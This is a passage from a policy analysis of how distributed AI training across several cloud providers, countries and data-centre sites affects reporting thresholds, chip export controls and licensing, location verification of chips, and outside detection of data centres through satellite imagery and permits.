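where C is the legal threshold and R is a limit on operations per second. For jobs that run at the same time, the method adds up only those that exchange more than a set amount of data. To catch the parts of a larger run, providers would have to report jobs well below the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations for a threshold of 10²⁶.

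These checks depend on recognising the same customer at different providers. Company names aren't enough, because subsidiaries can sign separate contracts, so providers would need a common identifier for each ultimate owner. Tax numbers and checks on beneficial owners could supply one. An owner identifier would not connect five independent firms that train a model together, because they have different owners. Requiring customers to declare which model each job is for would cover that case if the firms reported honestly.

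Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with coded identifiers to protect their privacy. This would hide a small customer reasonably well, but perhaps not a frontier developer, because there are so few that an official could probably guess which one had rented 80,000 chips. The size and timing of the order would reveal a good deal about the developer's plans, so developers have a legitimate interest in keeping the reports secret.

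Reporting to a public authority has an advantage over sharing reports between cloud providers, because American antitrust law may restrict what competing companies can exchange. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what providers may share, and note that the antitrust authorities have already accepted well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two providers could use it to discover that they share a customer, and then ask only that customer to explain.

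Voluntary reporting is a weaker option. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would allow providers to report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies the "legal clarity" to do so. That could help when a provider already suspects misuse, but a provider that hosts one-fifth of a split run may not suspect anything.

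False alarms are a larger problem than Seferis and Fist assume. They want R to be low enough that a customer staying below it would need at least three to four years to train a frontier model. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model and a three-year period, R would be about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. Any customer that kept that many chips busy would face inspection, whatever it was using them for. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many more can afford 1,000 H100s. The world had 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for more than 15,000 jobs of that size, although many of those chips belonged to companies that used them internally.

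Classifying workloads could shorten the list. Providers already measure power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are, and software can use these measurements to classify a job as training or not. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their jobs, and it becomes less accurate when a run spans several providers. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if undeclared training is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 large jobs were undeclared training, and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495 others.

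Reinforcement learning makes classification even harder, because chips that generate attempts at problems do much the same work as chips that serve users. Egan and Heim already found it difficult to tell training from serving without looking at the customer's data. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see that data.

Traffic between providers is a more direct clue. Kryś and colleagues think that monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges, and with which addresses, might reveal a split run, though this would be difficult unless providers compared their records. Seferis and Fist, who are more confident, argue that a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so one that does would stand out. They argue that even if traffic were cut a thousandfold, training a frontier model would still produce a detectable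 amount. They acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication.

Recent runs have not reached that point, but they weaken the argument. Seferis and Fist dismissed low-communication training partly because the tests they knew of involved models of at most a billion weights, but Covenant-72B has since reached 72 billion. Its participants still exchanged gigabytes of data in every round, but many ordinary cloud customers send that much too. Legitimate training jobs also send data between sites more often now that companies link campuses and distribute reinforcement learning. Traffic can justify asking a customer for an explanation, but it is unlikely to prove by itself that the customer is splitting a training job across providers.

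Every remedy also requires providers in other countries to cooperate. Seferis and Fist consider this the main difficulty, because the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Egan and Heim warn that if the US acted alone, customers who value privacy might move to countries with looser rules. They propose starting with Europe and Japan and eventually creating an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering.

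The November rule shows that the US has some power over foreign providers in the meantime, because it applies to data centres worldwide that use the controlled chips. But it makes each operator responsible for its own customers and doesn't create a shared record of what those customers rent elsewhere. A foreign provider may also be unable to hand over customers' details without breaking local privacy law. Egan and Heim suggest that the US could ultimately withhold chips from providers that refuse to cooperate, though this threat would be less effective against a provider able to buy chips from China.

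## Export controls that depend on where chips are

The US can threaten to withhold chips from uncooperative cloud providers because it already controls exports of advanced AI chips. The controls date from October 2022 and mainly target China. Unlike reporting thresholds, they apply before training starts and don't rely on what a developer reports about its own training run. But they work by restricting which countries and companies can have chips, and distributed training lets a developer train one model on chips in several countries.

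### How a chip licence works

Whether a company can export an AI chip depends on the chip's specifications, the destination, the end user and the conditions of the licence.

The specifications apply to each chip separately. The current policy for China comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. It uses two measures. One is total processing performance, the same score that BIS uses in its November rule on remote access. The other is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory. To qualify for the more lenient treatment, a chip must score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X:

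| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth | Policy for exports from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 16,000 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | Just under 21,000 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

A presumption of denial means that BIS normally refuses a licence. Until January, BIS applied this policy to all the chips in the table. It now considers each application on its merits if the chips are below the limits and go directly from the United States to a user in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if the chips reach China through a third country, or if a Chinese company wants them for a site abroad. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

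The restriction on Chinese companies' foreign sites dates from November 2023. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that exporters need a licence if a buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer is. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* explains that companies had asked whether this rule still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) adds that the guidance covers computers and other products containing the chips.

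Data centres that already have chips that were delivered without a required licence can keep using them until BIS gives further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

An exporter that wants a case-by-case decision also has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not face delays because of the sale, and shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
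- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must have security measures in place and check its own customers, so that nobody gets unauthorised remote access.
- The application must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is.

These conditions cover who will use the chips, but BIS doesn't mention in its summary whether the buyer plans to link them to chips at other sites.

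On 19 November 2026, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for Nvidia and AMD. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, for buyers including Alibaba and Tencent. Approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

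### Country limits under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious US attempt to limit computing power by place. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips without a national limit, and countries under an arms embargo could expect refusals. Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. At about 16,000 units per H100, that was enough for

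790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Small orders did not count towards the allocation, and approved data-centre companies had separate limits. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The allocations therefore illustrate how a country limit would work but provide no evidence of how well one works in practice.

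Suppose that three countries had each used their full allocation, and that one developer could rent all the chips. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed for 100 days, the largest possible runs would be:

| Chips used in the run | H100s | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One country's allocation | 50,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Three countries' allocations, linked | 150,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

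The linked run would be three times as large as any of the countries could manage alone, and nearly as large as Grok 4's, without any country exceeding its limit. The allocation would still limit how many chips each country had, but no longer the size of the training runs that used them.

The rule's limits on companies would have been harder to get around by linking sites. A cloud provider with the highest level of approval could have placed at most 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the group of close allies, and at most 25% in all such countries together. By linking sites in three of those countries, the provider might have used up to 21% of its AI computing power for a single run, but adding more countries could not have raised that share above 25%.

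### What pooling adds

Europe is a useful test of how much a region can gain by linking scattered chips. US export controls don't stop most European countries from buying chips, but Europe has relatively few and they are spread over many sites. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for RAND, estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the US.

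With the same assumptions as before, the most that Europe could do in one 100-day run is

123,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

which is about two-thirds of Grok 4's compute. The American chips could perform 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. If Europe's chips were divided equally among eight sites, each site alone could manage about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Linking them would allow a run eight times as large, but Europe would still have less than a tenth of the American capacity.

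Even that overstates what Europe could achieve, because it assumes that every chip in Europe is free for the same job. Infrequent synchronisation could reduce the total further. Epoch AI estimates that eight sites using DiLoCo would get the same result as a single site with about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

RAND's totals probably cover only some of the chips in each region, since together they come to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's world total. Comparing Europe with the United States is fair only if RAND's figures cover a similar share of the chips in both. However, the difference between the two is very large. Epoch AI puts each of the world's largest data centres at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice RAND's figure for all of Europe.

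Andersson Lipcsey and Negele conclude that distributed training "does not add chips" but could let Europe train frontier models on the chips it has. They see larger benefits for electricity supply and politics. Utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one multi-gigawatt site, and developers can apply for grid connections in several countries at once. More governments would also gain from hosting a site, which could make agreement easier.

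Confirmed and likely projects would bring Europe to about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, against at least 19.4 million in the United States. Europe's capacity would rise from about an eleventh of the American total to about a sixth. That gain would come from buying chips, and linking sites would only help Europe use them.

The same reasoning applies to countries under export controls. A control that works by keeping a country's total number of chips low still works when the country links its sites. But if the country already has many chips in clusters too small for frontier training, linking them removes an obstacle that the control's designers may have relied on. Licensing decisions can easily matter more than linking. If all 879,000 of the chips that BIS approved for China were H200s, they would have about seven times the peak capacity that RAND found in Europe.

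Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers can train models on a mix of chips or across several sites. In 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a system called H2 that trained a model with 100 billion weights on more than 1,000 chips from several makers. Such a system would help Chinese developers who have a mixture of older Nvidia chips, licensed chips and Chinese chips. The evidence for training across sites is weaker. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said in 2024 that a Chinese company had trained a model across several data centres with different kinds of chip, but he named neither the company nor the model. Neither case establishes that a Chinese developer has trained a frontier model on mixed chips or across sites.

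Training across a border with data parallelism also moves the model across it, because every site holds a complete copy of the weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for many exports of weights from closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so it could have restricted some cross-border runs even when the chips were in permitted places. BIS stopped enforcing that requirement along with the rest of the rule. For training runs that send data between EU countries, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend clarifying how Europe's data-protection and sovereignty rules apply.

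### Controlling chips or the links between them

Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls on chips will remain important for the foreseeable future, because distributed training doesn't reduce the need for compute and the companies with the most chips can also adopt any improvements to the technique. They add that fast memory, which can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, will continue to favour developers with more money.

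This argument about who will lead is convincing, but an export control can also fail by letting a country get closer to the leaders. Distributed training makes small groups of chips more valuable to a developer that can't buy enough for one large cluster, so enforcers have to take smaller diversions seriously.

Controls on each chip's performance have a similar weakness. A B200 has about 2.25 times the peak speed of an H200, so a company that could buy only H200s would need a little over twice as many to match a B200 cluster. It would also need more electricity and networking equipment, which it could spread over several sites. Ansari observes that export controls assume officials can stop buyers from combining weaker chips, yet the controls provide no means of doing so. The January rule's limit on shipments to China relative to American sales is a better safeguard here because it applies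 to the number of chips, however the buyer connects them.

Controls on networking equipment are likely to weaken more. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication training could make some types of interconnect much less important, so a country that couldn't buy equipment for a petabit link could still train across sites.

The connections inside a machine matter as much as before, and Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should focus more on this short-range networking and on memory speed. The US has tried controlling the speed of links between chips before. The first rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800 for the Chinese market, which calculated about as fast as an H100 on AI workloads but had slower links to other chips. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, so good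 engineering can evidently make up for some of the effect of slower links, at least in a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the current frontier.

BIS removed the link-speed test in October 2023. The January 2026 rule requires applicants to report a chip's link speed but sets its limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. It therefore follows half of Kryś and colleagues' advice.

### Checking a chip's location with a timed signal

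A licence specifies where a chip should go, but doesn't reveal whether it stays there. Location verification tries to answer that question by measuring how long the chip takes to reply to a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and the new number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
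3. The server checks the signature and measures the time since it sent the message.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance that a signal could have travelled in that time.

If t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed, the chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = v × t ÷ 2

Nothing can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore comes from a chip at most

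300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the whole journey is through fibre. The 1,500 km figure is safer for enforcement because radio signals travel faster than light in fibre. The time the chip takes to produce its signature makes the true distance shorter still.

Delaying a reply would only make the chip seem farther away. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, because the network might be busy or the route indirect. In Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn, the round trip took 21 milliseconds. Based on that time alone, the chip could be up to 3,150 km from the server, about three times the real distance.

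The method therefore works best when a trusted server is close to the chip and far from any prohibited destination. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds would rule out mainland China, since even the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. In Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within about one millisecond. Using several servers can narrow down the location, because each reply time limits how far the chip can be from that server. A chip near a border may still need a physical inspection.

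The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key, another device near the server could reply in the chip's place. A missing reply doesn't prove that the chip was diverted, because it might be broken, switched off or disconnected.

This kind of check works on each chip separately, so splitting a training run across sites doesn't weaken it. An official can verify 100,000 chips at ten sites in the same way as 100,000 at one, provided there are enough servers nearby. But a chip's reply doesn't show what job it is doing or which other chips are involved. If a developer links five campuses in five permitted countries, every chip will pass the check, and the results will look the same as if five unrelated companies were training five different models. The check also won't identify someone using the chips remotely through a cloud provider.

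The results, combined with a registry of owners, could show how many chips a company has in each country, but not whether it is using them together.

### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

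The bill doesn't require timed signals. Commerce could choose them, or periodic inspections or inventories at the approved destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements by companies as another option.

The choice of how to verify chips' locations matters more when the chips are spread over many sites. Inspectors must visit each site to count its chips, so ten small data centres take more work than one large one, even with the same number of chips. Company statements can easily cover many sites but add little independent evidence. Timed signals can also cover many sites and don't rely on the owner's word, but they require technology that the industry has not used for this purpose on a large scale.

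Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether chipmakers can provide that technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America's account of the interview says Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. Foster supports the bill, so Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. Faisal reports that on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This suggests that some form of tracking is practical, though it might not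 stop a determined smuggler.

Rehman, who has no legal background, makes two criticisms of the committee's text. Periodic inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive. And a year is a long time to wait for a requirement in such a fast-moving field. Distributed training makes the first problem worse, because inspectors who visit several sites in turn could count the same chips twice. Inspecting all the sites at once, or recording each chip's identity, would prevent that.

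The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the Senate was preparing to add it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, and that the Chinese embassy had condemned the plan. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) reported that by November House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports to China. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills. *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, describes Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of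 becoming law.

The other two bills would change what companies can export. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Faisal notes that H200 sales would still be decided case by case. The Match Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Both bills would limit the number or quality of chips available to China, which would affect a distributed training run as much as a centralised one.

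### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, relies on whistleblowers instead of technology. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025. It would reward people who report export violations with 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. It is not one of the three bills that Scott agreed to add to the defence bill.

Whistleblowers could provide information that a location check can't. An engineer who helps connect several data centres may know who really controls them and what they are training, even if every chip is where its owner declared it. But the bill would reward that information only if it revealed an export violation, and linking chips that a company lawfully holds in several countries is not in itself a violation.

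## Whether many mid-sized sites are harder to observe from outside

Observers outside the company can track large data centres through satellite images, building permits, utility records and company filings. Epoch AI estimates that it has used such evidence to track nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity. Outside observers don't need location checks, which work only on chips built to respond to them, or whistleblowers, who have to be willing to talk. Training one model at many smaller sites makes some of the tracking harder but leaves other parts almost unchanged.

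### Four tasks for an outside observer

To measure a split training run, an observer has to find each site, estimate its capacity, identify its owner or user, and show that it shares the run with the other sites. Different evidence serves each task:

| Task | Most useful evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Find a site | News, company announcements, permits, requests for grid connections, satellite images | Small sites attract little news and can look like ordinary buildings |
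| Estimate its capacity | Cooling equipment, backup generators, substations, gas turbines | Equipment indicates what a building could support, not how many chips are inside |
| Identify its owner or user | Permits, tax agreements, company filings, chip sales | Rental contracts are often secret |
| Show that it shares a run | Fibre construction and contracts, network equipment, company statements | A link makes joint training possible but doesn't prove that it happened |

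The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at known sites but poor for finding data centres from scratch, because the main buildings look generic.

Once observers know a site's location, they can use images to expose false or optimistic statements about it. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems not to have neared completion until around August. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permission for 15.

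Power generation can also leave evidence in the air. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports measurements from TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that monitors air pollution over the United States every hour. TEMPO detected emissions from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a newer Memphis data centre owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These emissions rose as the plant expanded and far exceeded what its permit implied. But each TEMPO pixel covers about 9 square kilometres, so the method suits large, concentrated sources. Twenty 50 MW sites that bought their electricity from the grid would produce no comparable plume.

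Infrared images might help detect smaller or concealed sites, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes them as particularly promising for this purpose. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists its use on data centres as a subject for future research.

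### How Epoch AI tracks data centres

The most detailed public attempt at outside observation is Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers work through these steps:

1. They collect leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.
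2. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.
3. They follow construction in repeated images and read permits, tax agreements and company statements. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they list the generators and their capacity.
4. They count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat the units can remove, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products.
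5. They convert that figure into electrical power and then into a number of chips. If they don't know the type of chip, they assume that the site contains whatever its owner was buying one quarter earlier.
6. They compare the result with any other evidence and settle on the most credible figure.

The main calculations are

IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

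number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The server and network overhead is about 1.74 for a recent Nvidia design, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts in practice.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. Other estimates have been less exact. The cooling model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of the available reference figures, and this test somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same data. More cautiously, Epoch AI says that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true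 value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 200 MW, that range is roughly 140 to 280 MW.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, and later learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Such mistakes are easier to catch when there are several sources to compare. Epoch AI had six for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and the resulting power estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

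The database has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes an initial 13 American sites with about 15% of global AI compute. In July 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put the database's coverage at roughly 27%, with more than 60 sites open or under construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database now has 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW.

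Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing half is not made up only of sites it looked for and failed to find. Its coverage is therefore weak evidence of how well a determined search would do.

Its first stated blind spot is sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of compute. Standard Amazon buildings are also hard to assess, because they can contain tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Some local governments don't publish permits, and even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is renting it.

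### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia is a good test of these methods in a country that publishes less than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone had few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings probably didn't contain powerful AI chips. That left four buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

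They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording the image. Epoch AI's database entry, *Huawei Horinger*, reconstructs the site's history from dated images. Land clearing began in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The first building was operating by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in December, based partly on a local government notice that construction had finished.

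Observers therefore had about 20 months between the first ground clearance and the first working building, which is useful warning for a regulator.

The number of chips is less certain than the cooling capacity. Epoch AI multiplied the 286 MW capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the district, to get about 217 MW. The three operating buildings account for 170 MW of that. Cottier and Bye then inferred the type of chip from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

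That uncertainty has little effect on their main comparison, which puts Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or nearer 5% using Epoch AI's current figure of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. The uncertainty would matter a great deal if a rule set a limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The four buildings have enough cooling for about 70 MW each on average. If Huawei had put them in four cities, each would have fallen into the size range where Epoch AI's coverage is weakest. The dense cooling equipment would still have been visible, but observers would have had to find four sites instead of one. They can measure a site whose existence is public, as they did at Horinger, but that doesn't show they could find an unannounced one without a ceremony or government notice to alert them.

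### One gigawatt at one, five or twenty sites

The table compares 1 GW of IT power at a single site with the same power split across five sites of 200 MW or twenty of 50 MW. It assumes 1.2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, about the ratio at Colossus 2, and chips running at 30% of their peak speed for 100 days. The costs are based on Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| | One site | Five sites | Twenty sites |
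|---|---|---|---|
| IT power per site | 1 GW | 200 MW | 50 MW |
| H100-equivalents per site | 1.2 million | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| Largest run at one site | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cost per site | $38 billion | $7.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Data centres of similar or greater size | Two above 1 GW in Epoch AI's database | About 140 above 100 MW in 2023 | About 500 above 10 MW in 2023 |

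A single 50 MW site with the latest chips could train a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an observer who overlooked one of the twenty sites would miss significant computing capacity. With chips like Horinger's, the same site could reach only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Gigawatt sites are still exceptional, but may not be for long, because the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Sites of 50 MW are far more common. The figure of 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which cites research from 2023. It may be too low. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in China alone in 2023, so either many of those are smaller than 10 MW or the global estimate missed many. *38 MW Data Centers Surge in Texas* (Espresso,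 2026), a news digest, cites an AFCOM industry survey that put the average American data centre at 38 MW in 2025. If that is right, a 50 MW site is only 12 MW above the American average.

Satellite images can still reveal a mid-sized site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A 50 MW site is well above that, so an analyst looking at the right image would probably recognise it as a data centre. Dense cooling equipment could then identify it as a likely AI site, as it did at Horinger, but it is difficult to check hundreds of candidates this way.

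Observing many mid-sized sites from outside depends more on money and patience than on technology. A recent high-resolution image costs between hundreds and several thousand dollars, so photographing 500 sites once would cost a few million dollars at most. A government could easily afford that, though a campaign group might struggle to.

Spreading training across many sites creates more evidence of other kinds, but each piece stands out less. Twenty sites need twenty grid connections, sets of permits and building crews, so there are more records and more people who know something. But a utility's staff would remember a 1 GW request for years and may process a 50 MW one as routine, and there may be no single office that sees all twenty. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile.

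Below 10 MW, observers can no longer reliably recognise a data centre from outside. Small data centres can occupy part of an existing office or industrial building and show none of the usual external features. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: controlling new chips, supervising known sites and finding hidden ones. They argue that as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, finding hidden sites becomes unmanageable first.

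Some significant runs already fit at that scale without splitting. Under the table's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than GPT-4 needed. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could already complete about 70 such runs in the time the original took, so a single run would need only about a seventieth of the site.

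### Finding one site and finding them all

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate discovering a programme from measuring it. Suppose that observers find each of n sites with probability p, and that finding one has no effect on the chance of finding another. Then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of finding all of them = pⁿ

For twenty sites, the results are as follows. The probabilities are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real ones.

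| Chance of finding each site | At least one found | All twenty found | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | Practically zero | 4 |
| 90% | Practically 100% | 12% | 18 |

Each additional site gives an outside observer another chance to discover that something is going on, since detecting one site is enough. But it also makes a complete count harder, because the observer has to detect every site.

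Splitting a programme across many sites makes it harder to discover only if each site is very hard to find. If observers had a 99% chance of finding a single 1 GW site, they would be less likely to find at least one of twenty smaller sites only if their chance of finding each was below about 21%. Finding every site is much harder. To have a 90% chance of finding all twenty, observers would need about a 99.5% chance of finding each one.

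If observers had a 90% chance of finding each of the twenty sites, they would miss two on average and underestimate the total by 10%. Estimates made with Epoch AI's method can easily be off by more than that at a single site. An error of 10% would hardly matter to someone estimating a company's overall capacity, but it could matter a lot under a treaty that banned large runs, because each missing site could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The observers also wouldn't know that two sites were missing, since they couldn't infer from the eighteen they had found that there were twenty.

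It is unrealistic to assume that each discovery is independent. A company's sites often share a design, contractors and equipment, so finding one makes the others easier to find. Epoch AI recognised Amazon's Mississippi buildings because it had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana, and it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for Meta's. A leaked list of locations or a supplier's delivery records could reveal every site at once.

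Shared features can also hide all the sites at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that observers know how to recognise the design. If they do, they have a 40% chance of finding each site. Otherwise, they find none. The average chance per site is still 20%, but the chance of finding at least one drops from 99% to 50%. In the extreme case, observers find either every site or none, so the chance of finding at least one and the chance of finding all both equal the chance of finding any given site. The 99% in the table is therefore too high wherever one method of concealment could defeat every search, and the 12% is too low wherever one discovery leads to the rest.

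### Tying several sites to one training run

An observer who finds twenty data centres still has to establish that they belong to one programme, and outside evidence is weakest on this point.

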